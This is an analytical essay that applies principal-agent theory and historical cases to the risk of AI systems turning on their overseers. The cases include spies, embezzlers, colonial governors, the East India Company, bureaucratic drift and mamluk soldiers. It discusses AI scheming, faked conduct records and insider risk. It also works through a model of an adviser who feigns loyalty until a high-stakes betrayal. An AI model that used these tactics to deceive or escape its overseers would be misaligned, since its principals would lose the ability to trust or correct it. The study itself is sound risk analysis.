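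Christiano replied that his story does not need unusually large rents. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, quote him comparing AI to a rising China, which makes Americans richer unless the two countries come into conflict. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich, and the damage would come later, from how they used their wealth. Agency models do not cover that later damage. For example, they include an employee's wages, but not the harm if he saves them, buys a gun and shoots his employer.

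Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can completely change the best contract. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. But in many AI scenarios, the danger is an action that nobody thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a principal who rewards lower carbon emissions could end up paying for a chemical reaction that lowers them by killing everyone, if the principal hadn't thought of that reaction.

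They were not very worried about enforcing contracts on AIs of roughly human ability, because they thought people would soon stop using any AI they could not hold to a contract. This assumes that people would notice the problem in time and still be able to stop.

Hanson replied that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, and had only said who bore the burden of proof. He added that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. Real employers often fail to foresee what their employees might do, he argued, so economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if omitting it made them useless. Carlier and Davidson responded that the conclusions of such models follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that this is also true of supply and demand, which economists still find useful.

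Hanson is right that a theory can be useful without being realistic. But his claim that smarter agents cause no more trouble holds only "all else equal", which is unlikely in practice. Intelligence affects the loyalty condition indirectly, by changing *p*, *r* and *G*. Hanson's own list of things that make agency harder includes hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily. A perfectly rational miner who can only work or idle has no way to use his intelligence against the owner. Clever AIs could also help principals catch other AIs, which would raise *p*. The economic literature gives good reasons to ask whether *p* will rise or fall as AI improves, but it does not answer that question.

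More recently, Rauba and colleagues applied the theory to existing software in which one AI hands out subtasks to others. The supervising AI does not see everything its subordinates have read, cannot interpret their weights, and often does not see their reasoning. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists already have names for much of what AI researchers call *scheming*, the secret pursuit of an AI's own goals. They recommend closer monitoring and rewards based on results to address hidden actions, and tests that separate real from superficial alignment to address hidden information.

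Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, doubt that economists can simply relabel the workers in their models as AIs. Most people dislike work, while developers might be able to train AI agents that never shirk. But developers can't specify everything they want in a training reward, just as an employer can't put everything in a contract, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." A mine owner can motivate a miner with a bonus because she knows he wants money, but she can't be sure what would motivate an AI agent.

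Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every AI agent to a person who would be held responsible for what it does, or letting AI agents hold assets that a court could seize. They also suggest keeping records of AI agents' past conduct, though an agent might be able to erase or fake its record. The threat of seizure would deter an agent only if it cared about keeping its assets. If it didn't, *r* would be zero, and no improvement in detection would make the agent better off staying loyal.

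## Planned betrayal and betrayal of opportunity

A subordinate who betrays a superior after years of good service may have intended to from the start, or may have been sincere until something changed. Imagine two bookkeepers at a charity. Anna took the job planning to empty the bank account as soon as the trustees let her sign cheques alone. Ben took it because he liked the charity. In his ninth year, when his wife's shop was failing, he took some of the charity's money, meaning to put it back by Friday. The day before each theft, the trustees would have seen an equally good record.

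Anna's theft is a *planned betrayal*, and her good conduct was a disguise. Ben's is a *betrayal of opportunity*, because his honesty was real and he might have retired without stealing anything if the shop had done well. A loan from the trustees might have prevented Ben's theft, but Anna would have taken the loan and stolen anyway. A careful check of references might have exposed Anna, but it would have found nothing against Ben.

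### When an enemy should stop helping

The loyalty condition for expert agents can't describe Anna, who passes up small thefts to get a large one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this kind of patience. In the model, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Promises don't help, because a traitor can make them too, so only conduct can show who is reliable.

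In a simplified version, a minister has an adviser who is either a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. On each matter she must choose between two courses of action, and only the adviser knows which is right. He recommends one, she decides, and she then finds out whether he told the truth. A friend always tells the truth. If she follows true advice on a matter with a stake of 4, she gains 4 and an enemy loses 4, and if she follows a lie, the gain and loss are reversed. After one lie she knows he is an enemy and ignores him from then on, so he can deceive her only once.

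Suppose five matters come up, and the minister follows the adviser's recommendations until he lies.

| Matter on which the enemy lies | Stake | Enemy's total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | −1 |
| Fourth | 20 | 11 |
| Fifth | 5 | −24 |

He should help her three times, losing 9, and then deceive her on the fourth matter, where the stake is high enough to make up for the loss.

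A friend would have given the same three true answers, so a minister who first thought there was a 60% chance that he was a friend should still think so when the fourth matter arrives. Following him is then worth the risk on average, but she has a 40% chance of losing 20.

Trust can grow only if some enemies give themselves away early. Suppose the minister starts with a 40% chance that her adviser is a friend, which is too low for her to follow him on the fourth matter. If a third of enemies lie on a small matter, then out of 100 advisers, 40 friends and 40 enemies will still have clean records, and the chance that an adviser with a clean record is a friend rises to 50%. Some enemies have a reason to lie early, because if they all waited, she would trust nobody on the fourth matter and they would gain nothing by waiting.

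The minister can also draw an enemy out by making it known that she will never consult him on the fourth matter. He then does best by lying immediately, and she loses 2 instead of 11. But if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that she will relent, he should wait. If the adviser is a friend, the policy also deprives her of his help where it is worth most.

The model assumes that the minister discovers every lie. This fits a slave soldier who deposes his sultan, because everyone soon finds out, but it doesn't fit spies, who can betray their employers secretly for years. If the minister discovered only one lie in ten, the enemy would do best by lying on all five matters, for an expected total of about 26. The model also assumes that the adviser's motives never change, so it can't describe Ben's case.

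### Americans who spied

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analysed 150 public cases for the US Defense Department. It concluded that very few people seek access to secrets intending to spy, and that most decide to later because of need, opportunity and their circumstances at the time. At least three of the 150, or 2%, obtained a security clearance while they were already spying. One of them, James Clark, had belonged to a spy ring for ten years when he lied about his Communist past on his application in 1986. The share who planned to spy may be somewhat higher, since others may have intended to spy but not yet started when they applied.

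Money was the most common motive, and 58 of the spies (39%) had debts that made them willing to sell information. Herbig and Wiskoff also found that 41 (27%) had been through a personal upheaval, such as a divorce or a death in the family, shortly before they first tried to spy. But Herbig and Wiskoff point out that most people have some kind of upset in any eight-month period.

Figures for trouble at work are higher. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) cites a study in which 78% of insiders had a bad experience at work, such as a poor review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over any secrets. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because few people get through a long career without a poor review or a quarrel.

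Individual cases show more clearly how a crisis can lead to betrayal. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was deep in debt after his marriage failed. A routine review of his clearance was approaching, and he feared that investigators would discover the debts and that he would lose his job. This fear seems to have been part of the reason he tried to sell documents on stealth aircraft to the Soviet Union in 1984. The FBI caught him.

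Jeffrey Carney, an air force sergeant in Berlin, was gay and knew his colleagues would despise him for it. He was miserable, and he asked his supervisors to take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling instead, and he spied for East Germany for years.

Herbig and Wiskoff recommended putting less effort into vetting applicants and more into monitoring people who already have access. This makes sense if most spies decide to spy after they gain access, though Cavanagh might have needed help with his debts more than another check. Monitoring has also missed spies. Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant, kept his top-secret clearance after a 1978 review, three years after he began spying.

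Spies are also rare, which adds to the difficulty. The number of Americans known to be spying or trying to spy peaked at 35 in 1985, when 4.3 million people held clearances, or about one known spy for every 120,000 clearances. About 80% of the 150 spies had shown at least one warning sign listed in the security rules, such as heavy drinking or debt. If only a tenth of all clearance-holders showed a warning sign, one who did would still have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being a known spy.

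Some cases fall between planned betrayal and betrayal of opportunity. Jonathan Pollard grew up vowing to move to Israel and become a hero, and in 1984 he used his job in US naval intelligence to sell secrets to the Israelis. He was loyal to Israel long before he took the job, but he seems to have decided to spy only once he had it. Divided loyalties like his have become a relatively more important motive. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) extended the collection to 209 people. Money was a motive for 45% of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 28% of those who began from 1990 onwards. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive in the later group, at 22%.

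### Embezzlers and saboteurs

For *Other People's Money* (1953), the criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed 133 prisoners who had abused positions of financial trust. He found the same sequence in their stories. Each had a money problem they felt unable to tell anyone about, such as a gambling debt. They realised they could solve it secretly through their job, which had already taught them the skills they needed. They also found a way to describe the theft that let them keep thinking of themselves as trustworthy, often by calling it borrowing and promising to put the money back.

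Cressey's work can't show how common people like Ben are, because he left out anyone who had taken the job intending to steal. His prisoners may also have told him stories that made them look better. Dorothy Zietz studied women imprisoned in California for similar crimes (1981) and found that many had stolen to help a husband or child, without the secret problem that Cressey described.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about workplace fraud. Well over 80% of the culprits in these surveys have no previous fraud charge or conviction, and those with more than ten years' service typically steal several times as much as those in their first year. This pattern would fit if most embezzlers were like Ben, or if they were like a patient Anna. Long service also gives people access to more money, which could also explain the larger thefts.

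Sabotage often has a more obvious trigger, such as dismissal. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the incidents in a study of sabotage against critical infrastructure computer systems. A dismissed employee has no job left to lose, so the loyalty condition would predict trouble from anyone who also has a grudge and a working password. How the employer handles the dismissal may matter too. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and several years later he hacked its systems. He said he did this because security staff had humiliated him, but he had a reason to blame someone else.

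### Montes and Ames

Ana Montes and Aldrich Ames both began betraying American intelligence agencies from the inside in 1985. Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency that September. Shaw and Sellers think Cuban intelligence may have recruited her while she was a student in Madrid. A later US indictment alleges that a fellow graduate student in Washington introduced her to the Cubans in 1984. She became one of the government's leading analysts on Cuba, won awards and took almost no money for spying. The FBI arrested her in 2001.

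Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he walked into the Soviet embassy in April 1985 and sold information for $50,000. He drank heavily and was in debt after a divorce. He later said he had meant to do it only once, but within two months he had given the KGB the names of nearly all the important Soviet agents he knew about. The KGB arrested many of them and shot some. He seems to have regretted his haste at least as much as the deaths. Ursula Wilder's *Psychology of Espionage* quotes him as saying that, had he known what the KGB would do, he would either not have sold the names or have "passed them out one by one."

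Ames had no plan to spy in the 1960s, so a background check then could not have uncovered one. Closer attention to his finances in 1989 might well have exposed him, since he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Montes had no unexplained wealth, and the best chance to stop her was before the agency hired her. Like the true advice of Sobel's enemy, her good work as an analyst won her trust and access. But she didn't have to save her betrayal for one important occasion, because her superiors didn't notice it.

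Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, apply the same distinction to AI systems that organisations trust with their data. A system could have a harmful tendency before deployment, perhaps because an enemy put it there. Or a trustworthy system could go wrong later because of new data, tampering, or a long series of changes to its instructions by well-meaning developers. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turn after joining. This is weak evidence about which route will be more common in AI, because none of the later causes they list has much in common with human motives such as a debt or a grudge.

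### The spies nobody caught

Studies of spies and embezzlers depend on cases that were discovered. CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk* argues that the number of known insiders in an organisation is a better measure of its ability to find them than of how many it has. Some stay hidden for decades. The FBI arrested Robert Lipka in 1996, 30 years after he left the National Security Agency, according to *Be Aware*, a guide on the website Military.com.

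Planned betrayals are probably harder to detect than betrayals of opportunity. A foreign intelligence service can train an infiltrator before she applies for a job, whereas someone who decides to spy after being hired often has to find a buyer, perhaps by telephoning an embassy that the FBI is watching. Of the 150 spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's collection, the authorities stopped 39 before they passed on any information. A foreign intelligence service had recruited only one of those 39. Many such recruits already had their jobs when the service approached them, so this is only indirect evidence about infiltrators.

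The same problem affects trends. Herbig found that 37% of known spies who began before 1980 lasted at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began from 1990 onwards, and called the decline heartening. But her collection ends in 2015, so a spy who began in 2012 could not be recorded as lasting five years. It also omits anyone who began in the 1990s and was still undetected by 2015.

Even allowing for this bias, betrayal of opportunity is probably the more common kind among Americans who have spied since 1947. If 5% of known spies had planned to spy before they took the job, and the authorities catch 60% of those who turn later but only 20% of planners, then by a rough calculation planners would make up about 14% of all spies. They would make up half only if the authorities were 19 times as likely to catch someone who turned later as someone who had planned it.

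The balance between planned betrayal and betrayal of opportunity may have been different in other times and places, because it depends partly on how enemies recruit. In 1934, Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby, a young Cambridge graduate who had no access to secrets, hoping that he would one day gain it. He joined Britain's Secret Intelligence Service in 1940, and in 1944 it put him in charge of its work against the Soviet Union.

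## Governors, trading companies and agencies that slip from control

Kim Philby had to hide what he was doing because he worked among the people he was betraying. A governor a thousand miles from the capital could often rob people openly, since he might finish his term and spend the money before anyone answered a complaint. Elected politicians have a similar problem even with agencies in their own capital, because the politicians who write a law eventually leave office, while the officials who carry it out stay on.

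### Roman governors

In the Roman Republic, a governor commanded the soldiers in his province and judged its most serious cases, and nobody could prosecute him until he left his post. From 149 BC, a permanent court in Rome tried former governors for extortion. Cicero, who prosecuted Gaius Verres in 70 BC for plundering Sicily, told the jury that Verres had planned to keep his first year's profits, spend the second year's on lawyers and protectors, and use the third year's, the largest, to bribe the jurors. Cicero may have exaggerated, as prosecutors do, but Verres went into exile before the trial ended.

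The court also convicted at least one man who seems to have been honest. Publius Rutilius Rufus had stopped Roman tax collectors from cheating the people of the province of Asia, now western Turkey. In 92 BC, jurors from the same class as the tax collectors found him guilty of extortion. He went to live among the people he had supposedly robbed, and they welcomed him. Other officials could have concluded that it was safer to let the tax collectors steal.

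An agent who can be punished only after he gives up power has a reason to keep it. Julius Caesar took command in Gaul in 58 BC with four legions, and by 50 BC he had about ten. His enemies in Rome had threatened to prosecute him for his conduct as consul, which they could do once he was a private citizen. When the Senate ordered him to disband his army in January 49 BC, he marched into Italy and started a civil war. Historians disagree about how likely a conviction was, and pride probably mattered too. Caesar was able to refuse the order because his soldiers expected him, not the Senate, to provide the land they hoped to farm when they retired.

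Commanding a powerful army did not by itself make a general turn on Rome. Pompey, who had no trial to fear, landed in Italy in 62 BC after conquering much of the Near East and sent his army home. The Senate then refused to give his veterans land for more than two years, which probably gave the next general less reason to do the same.

### Spanish viceroys

From the sixteenth century, the kings of Spain governed Mexico and Peru through viceroys, whose letters home took months. When a viceroy's term ended, a judge invited complaints from anyone and could fine the viceroy. This review, the *residencia*, resembled the Roman court. But a viceroy had no army like Caesar's, and he usually hoped for another post or a comfortable retirement in Spain. No viceroy of Mexico or Peru made himself an independent ruler in nearly three centuries.

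Viceroys ignored particular orders, and Castilian law gave them a legitimate way to do so. An official could declare that he obeyed an order but would not carry it out (*obedezco pero no cumplo*), and write back to explain why. In theory, the king would never knowingly command an injustice, so if an order was unjust, he must not have known some local fact.

In 1542, Charles V issued laws to protect native people, which would gradually have ended the colonists' rights to native labour. Officials in Mexico suspended the most unpopular parts and asked him to reconsider. The viceroy of Peru insisted on enforcing them, and rebel colonists killed him in 1546. By then, Charles had withdrawn the main provision. The disobedience in Mexico probably prevented a second revolt, but it harmed native people. Because the officials had asked Charles to reconsider, he at least knew that his order had not taken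 effect and could repeat it if he still meant it.

The Spanish Crown weakened its own control when it ran short of money. *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* examines the prices at which the Crown sold provincial governorships between 1670 and 1750. Governors could make a lot of money by forcing people to buy goods at inflated prices, and this was easier in some provinces than in others. During European wars, when the Crown was desperate for money and less choosy about buyers, governorships in these provinces sold for 16% more relative to the rest, a difference worth more than three years' pay for an army captain.

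The buyers in these provinces also tended to have lower social status. Guardado infers that they were worse governors, because the Crown had less control over people with no title or military career to lose. Their status is indirect evidence about their conduct, but provinces with larger wartime premiums had more uprisings while the Crown was selling offices than in the decades just after. This is a selection effect, because the sales attracted people who expected to profit from abusing the job.

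The Crown also sold seats on the high courts that supervised the governors. A later paper by Guardado, which the teaching website PoliSciData summarises, found that these sales made rebellions more likely. The judges who bought seats did less to restrain governors, perhaps because they had social and business ties to them.

### Captains who came home late

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, had a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its ships took six to eight months to reach the East. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, Erikson and Bearman (2006) traced the routes of 4,572 voyages to find out what the company's captains did there.

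By 1680, the Company had given up trading between Asian ports and wanted its captains to load its goods and come straight home. But it gave officers cargo space for their own goods, so a captain could make money by staying longer and trading from port to port. No captain recorded this trading in his log, so Erikson and Bearman counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than average and returned to a port after visiting at least two others. Between 1680 and 1764, 288 of 1,070 voyages (27%) met this test.

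Captains who knew the regions on their route were more likely to trade privately. When a captain had already been to at least four of those regions, 27 of 41 voyages counted as private trade, compared with 79 of 303 when he had been to none. Knowing the ports made private trade more profitable, though captains who meant to trade privately may also have sought out routes they knew.

The Company leased its ships and had to pay fees when they were late. These fees may have taken up to 36% of a season's profits. The directors complained constantly and made employees swear oaths and post bonds. Edward Barlow, a ship's mate who later became a private trader, wrote that people should "let their own consciences be the judge" of how they had kept the oath.

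The captains' disobedience may still have made the Company stronger in the long run. They found new ports at twice the rate of other captains and connected markets that had little contact with each other. When Erikson and Bearman removed the private voyages from their map of the trade around 1712, 1720 and 1728, the network split in two. Removing the same number of comparable voyages disrupted it much less. The Dutch company kept tighter control through a single headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta, and missed opportunities such as direct trade with China. So an agent who slips from control doesn't always leave the principal worse off, although the English directors never intended this result and tried to prevent it.

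Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concluded that the Company managed its employees mainly by letting them trade privately and dismissing those who went too far, and that salaries and bonds did little. In the loyalty condition for expert agents, private trade was the rent that an employee would lose if dismissed.

Distance weakens the threat of dismissal, mostly because it gives the agent time to steal again. The expert agent who turned down any gain up to 45 had a rent of 10 a year, a 50% chance of detection and a weight of 0.9 on the next year. Now suppose letters are so slow that he keeps his post for two more years. The expected cost of dismissal falls only to

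0.5 × 0.9³ × 10/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 36.

But he can now steal three times before the letter arrives. Unless this makes detection more likely, he will stay honest only if each theft would bring him less than about 13, which is 36/(1 + 0.9 + 0.81).

### Why the fur traders were easier to control

The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in what is now Canada from 1670, usually heard from its posts once a year. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, argue that it nevertheless restrained its managers through employment contracts, systems of control and a social life at the posts that suited its aims. Carlos and Nicholas (1993) later fitted a model to the Company's records and concluded that private dealing was a real danger but that the Company controlled it.

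Pay is part of the explanation. A University of Oxford case study describes generous yearly rewards for the managers, which gave them something to lose. The Company also let employees do some trapping for themselves and took a share of the proceeds, according to *Covenant Servants*, an article in the journal Manitoba History.

Geography probably helped at least as much. An East India captain commanded his own ship and could sell at dozens of ports. A man with a few stolen beaver pelts on Hudson Bay could hardly get them to Europe except on the Company's own supply ship, so he needed the captain's help and had to split the money with him. He gained less, and more people knew about the theft. The Company's agents could therefore behave better than the East India captains without being more honest. Employees still disobeyed orders and traded on the side, and historians disagree about how much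 the Company's policies achieved.

### From Bengal to Crown rule

In India, the East India Company itself slipped from control. It traded in Bengal with the permission of the Mughal emperor and his governor, the nawab. In 1717, the emperor allowed it to issue passes that exempted its goods from duty. Company officials soon used the passes for their private trade and sold them to local merchants, according to Robins's (2012) history of the Company. The nawab Alivardi Khan objected to the Company's defences around Calcutta, telling it, "You are merchants, what need have you of a fortress?"

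His successor, Siraj-ud-Daula, captured Calcutta in 1756. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive to recover the city and look for allies among the nawab's opponents. Clive plotted with one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, and in June 1757 he defeated a far larger army at Plassey and put Mir Jafar on the throne. Clive personally received £234,000. Over the next eight years, the Company installed four nawabs, and its leading officials collected £2.2 million in presents. When one of these nawabs, Mir Kasim, abolished internal duties for everyone, which made the Company's exemption worthless, the Company went to war with him. In 1765, the emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

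Much of this happened because the Company's men were freed from constraint. They had already been abusing their privileges for 40 years, and successive nawabs had forced them to make extra payments. As Mughal power crumbled and the Company acquired soldiers, nobody in Bengal could make them pay any longer. It is less clear that they betrayed their employers. The directors in London had no plan to conquer Bengal, but Robins argues that Clive was following their standing instructions to secure the Company's possessions, and they were delighted with the revenue.

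In 1772, a financial crisis forced the East India Company to ask the government for help. Parliament took control of the Company in stages over the next 86 years. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes the first two stages.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | The Regulating Act set up a governor-general with a council of four, and a loan came with recognition of the state's ultimate authority |
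| 1784 | The India Act gave six government appointees power to direct Company policy, and gave the government the final say on senior appointments |
| 1813 | Ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade, leaving it as an administrator |
| 1853 | Opened its civil service to competitive examination |
| 1858 | Transferred its powers to the Crown, after the rebellion of 1857 |

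London had formal authority over its governors in India, but the journey there was still long. The 1784 act declared that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's wishes, but Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large parts of it. London replaced him in 1805 and kept most of the territory, so a governor-general could reasonably expect that a successful conquest would stand even if it ended his career.

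### Governors with friends in London

Britain's other colonies came under the Colonial Office, which appointed governors for six years and could do little to supervise them. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2017) examines all 456 governors of 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the minister in charge could appoint whomever he liked. Ministers lasted about three years on average, so a governor often served part of his term under a relative or someone from his old school and the rest under a stranger.

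Xu could therefore compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a friend in charge. Governors raised 4% less revenue when a friend was in charge. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary on the website Microeconomic Insights, attributes most of the drop to tax exemptions for the settler elite. Connected governors also got posts that paid 10% more. Both differences disappeared after 1930, when an independent board took over appointments.

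Neither the governor's character nor his distance from London had changed, so the cause seems to be that he was less constrained. The effect is small, though, and revenue is only one measure of how well someone governs. Most of what these governors did, good or bad, apparently did not depend on whether the minister was a friend.

### Drift over time

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly a government limits pollution. One chamber of the legislature wants policy at 40 and the other wants it at 60. They compromise on a law meant to set it at 45, and give an agency the job of carrying it out. The agency's officials prefer 58, and they interpret the law to fit that preference.

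The chamber at 40 would like to restore 45, but a new law needs both chambers, and the chamber at 60 blocks any reversal because it much prefers 58. Any policy between 40 and 60 is safe from reversal, because moving it either way would displease one of the chambers. If the agency went to 70, both would vote to bring policy back to, say, 58, so officials who wanted 70 would do best to stop at 60. Political scientists call an agency's movement away from what the enacting legislators wanted *bureaucratic drift*.

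Those officials would never provoke a new law, however far they had moved from the original one. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out in 1983 that an agency Congress never punishes may be out of control, or it may be so afraid of punishment that it always does what Congress wants.

Until 1983, many American laws let a single chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision. In the example, the chamber at 40 could have undone the move to 58 by itself. The Supreme Court struck down these *legislative vetoes* in INS v. Chadha, because the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president. Since 1996, Congress has had a fast procedure for repealing new regulations, but the president can still veto the repeal. As the model predicts, repeals became more common when one party held both chambers and the presidency and could undo the other party's rules. Congress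 used the procedure successfully once before 2017, then 16 times under one-party control in 2017 and 2018.

### Controls set in advance

In two papers in the late 1980s, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Weingast concluded that if legislators can seldom reverse drift afterwards, they should prevent it when they write the law, by choosing the agency's procedures. American agencies generally have to announce a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and give reasons that a court can review. Officials therefore can't move to 58 without warning. The chamber at 40 learns of the plan while it can still cut the budget or hold hearings, and the groups that supported the law monitor the agency at their own expense.

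Procedures can also favour particular groups. The same officials will reach different decisions under a law that requires a company to prove that a chemical is safe than under one that requires the agency to prove that it is dangerous. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought that legislators could use such procedures to keep policy close to the original bargain without knowing in advance what questions would come up.

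This probably overstates how well procedures work. Steven Balla tested the idea in 1998 on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors, and found that the comment process did not favour the doctors Congress had meant to help. Procedures also protect the original bargain from later voters. If an election moves the two chambers' preferred policies to 70 and 80, a rule that holds policy at 45 prevents drift even though few people still want 45.

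Agencies do often respond to elected politicians. In 1991, Dan Wood and Richard Waterman examined how actively several American agencies enforced the law under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and found that all the agencies changed course in response to political pressure. New appointments at the top had the most effect, more than budgets or legislation. But Wood had earlier found that the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of clean-air law held up well against the Reagan administration's efforts to weaken it, partly, he thought, because the staff were committed to the work.

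### Autonomy that agencies earn

An agency can also slip from control by being good at its job. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter studied three American departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to set most of their own policy, while the Department of the Interior did not. He argued that the first two gained this freedom because they had built a reputation for doing things nobody else could do and had supporters in many groups and both parties. The Post Office began free delivery to farms as a small experiment in 1896. Within a few years, the farmers who relied on it would have punished any politician who tried to stop it.

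Carpenter's officials did not need to deceive anyone to gain autonomy. Politicians deferred to them, sometimes against their own preferences, because overruling them would have been unpopular or meant losing their expertise. Their autonomy had limits. Gifford Pinchot made the Forest Service one of the most admired agencies in the country, but President Taft dismissed him in 1910 for publicly attacking the Secretary of the Interior.

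A capable organisation can also use its strength to avoid reform. Britain introduced competitive examinations for its civil service in 1870, and *Resisting Reform* (Brufal, 2025) argues that powerful departments kept their old hiring habits while weaker ones had to comply. If that is right, the most powerful agencies may be the hardest to reform.

### American courts and presidents

Two recent US Supreme Court decisions have changed who controls American agencies. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law as long as it was reasonable. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. If the agency in the example argued that an ambiguous phrase allowed 58, a judge who read it as 45 would now have to strike the rule down.

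The second decision, Trump v. Slaughter, came on June 29, 2026. Since 1935, the Court had allowed Congress to bar presidents from dismissing the heads of some agencies except for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court now ruled six to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, because they exercise executive power and the Constitution gives all of that power to him. Members of dozens of similar bodies have probably lost their protection too. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. It found that the administration had not let the governor it was trying to dismiss argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

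Since appointments were the strongest tool in Wood and Waterman's study, the power to dismiss should make agencies follow the president more closely. It won't necessarily bring them closer to the law that Congress passed. Suppose the president wants policy at 70. He can now replace commissioners until they choose 70. Both chambers would prefer 60, but he can veto any bill that sets policy there, and they would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, made a similar point about Congress taking back power it has given to agencies.

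The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what Congress could still do. It could require a minimum number of commissioners present for a decision, which would let the Senate paralyse an agency by refusing to confirm new members. It could also require more than a simple majority to approve a decision, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other party. Either rule would also slow the agency down when it was doing what Congress wanted.

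The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom agency heads appoint, but its reasoning may also threaten the job protections of ordinary civil servants, who stay in their jobs when governments change. Those protections make it easier for civil servants to drift from the law, but also to resist a president who wants to ignore it.

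## Loyalty instilled by upbringing

The Spanish Crown, the East India Company and the US Congress all had to rely on adults who already had their own values. Some rulers instead took children and raised them to be loyal, years before giving them weapons or an office. Parents also shape their children's values, though seldom to secure their loyalty, and many come to depend on those children in old age.

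### How to raise a loyal soldier

From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers built their armies around slave soldiers. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, means "one owned". The system reached its fullest form in Egypt, where mamluks themselves ruled from 1250 to 1517.

Dealers bought boys from outside the Muslim world, at first mostly Turks from the steppes. A boy arrived in Cairo without relatives or friends. The sultan's officials put him in a barracks with other new boys, where he studied the Qur'an and then spent years learning to ride, shoot and use a lance. When he finished, the sultan freed him and gave him weapons and an income, typically the taxes from a piece of land. His sons could not inherit the land or become mamluks themselves, so the sultan had to import new boys in every generation.

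This was supposed to leave the soldier with nobody to be loyal to except his master and the boys he had trained with. He had no cousins to favour and no home district to defend, and he could not found a noble family. The eleventh-century vizier Nizam al-Mulk quotes a poet who thought one obedient slave better than three hundred sons, because the sons want their father dead and the slave wants glory for his master.

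The historian Ibn Khaldun, who moved to Egypt in 1382, thought that these soldiers had saved Islam. Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* quotes his explanation that the buyers paid more than the boys were worth and treated them well, until the boys were ready to die for their masters. There is some support for his view, since Mamluk armies beat the Mongols in 1260, took the crusaders' last major city in 1291, and kept foreign conquerors out of Egypt for more than 250 years.

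Petry argues that the training also had unintended effects. Isolation led mamluks to despise civilians and to fear them, since civilians greatly outnumbered them. Many came to believe they deserved a large share of the state's income in return for protecting the state.

The design also had a weakness, because a mamluk's loyalty was tied to one master. In terms of the loyalty condition for expert agents, his upbringing was meant to give him a conscience about betraying that master (*m*), and his dependence on the master gave him a rent to lose (*r*). When the master died, the next ruler might stop paying the rent, and the soldier might have less of a conscience about betraying a man who had not brought him up.

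### Samarra and Cairo

Caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled the Abbasid empire from 833 to 842, bought many Turkish soldiers and moved them with his court to a new capital at Samarra, north of Baghdad. They served him until he died, and then served his son al-Wathiq. The next caliph, al-Wathiq's brother al-Mutawakkil, tried to reduce their power. He ordered officials to seize the estates of Wasif, a general whom al-Mu'tasim had bought as a slave. In December 861, Turkish officers murdered al-Mutawakkil in his palace and made his son al-Muntasir caliph.

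According to *Tabari Volume 34*, part of a translation of the main medieval history of the period, the officers forced al-Muntasir to remove his two brothers as heirs and later had him killed. Other historians say only that he may have been poisoned. By 870, soldiers had overthrown the next three caliphs. Loyalty among the Turks had also weakened by then, and the ordinary soldiers mutinied against their own commanders as well as the court.

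Samarra is a limited test of upbringing because historians disagree about how its soldiers were recruited. Some think the caliph bought boys and had them trained. Others think most recruits were grown men, captured in war and valued because they could already fight. If the second group is right, Samarra is evidence about relying on foreign soldiers but provides little evidence about the effects of upbringing.

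The Egyptian evidence is better. In the 1240s, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought at least a thousand Turkish mamluks as his bodyguard. He died in 1249, during an invasion by Louis IX of France, and his mamluks helped to defeat the French and capture Louis. Al-Salih's son Turan Shah then arrived to claim the throne, intending to replace his father's officers with his own men. The mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250. Some of them supported the rule of al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had also been a slave, and the throne soon passed to one of the officers.

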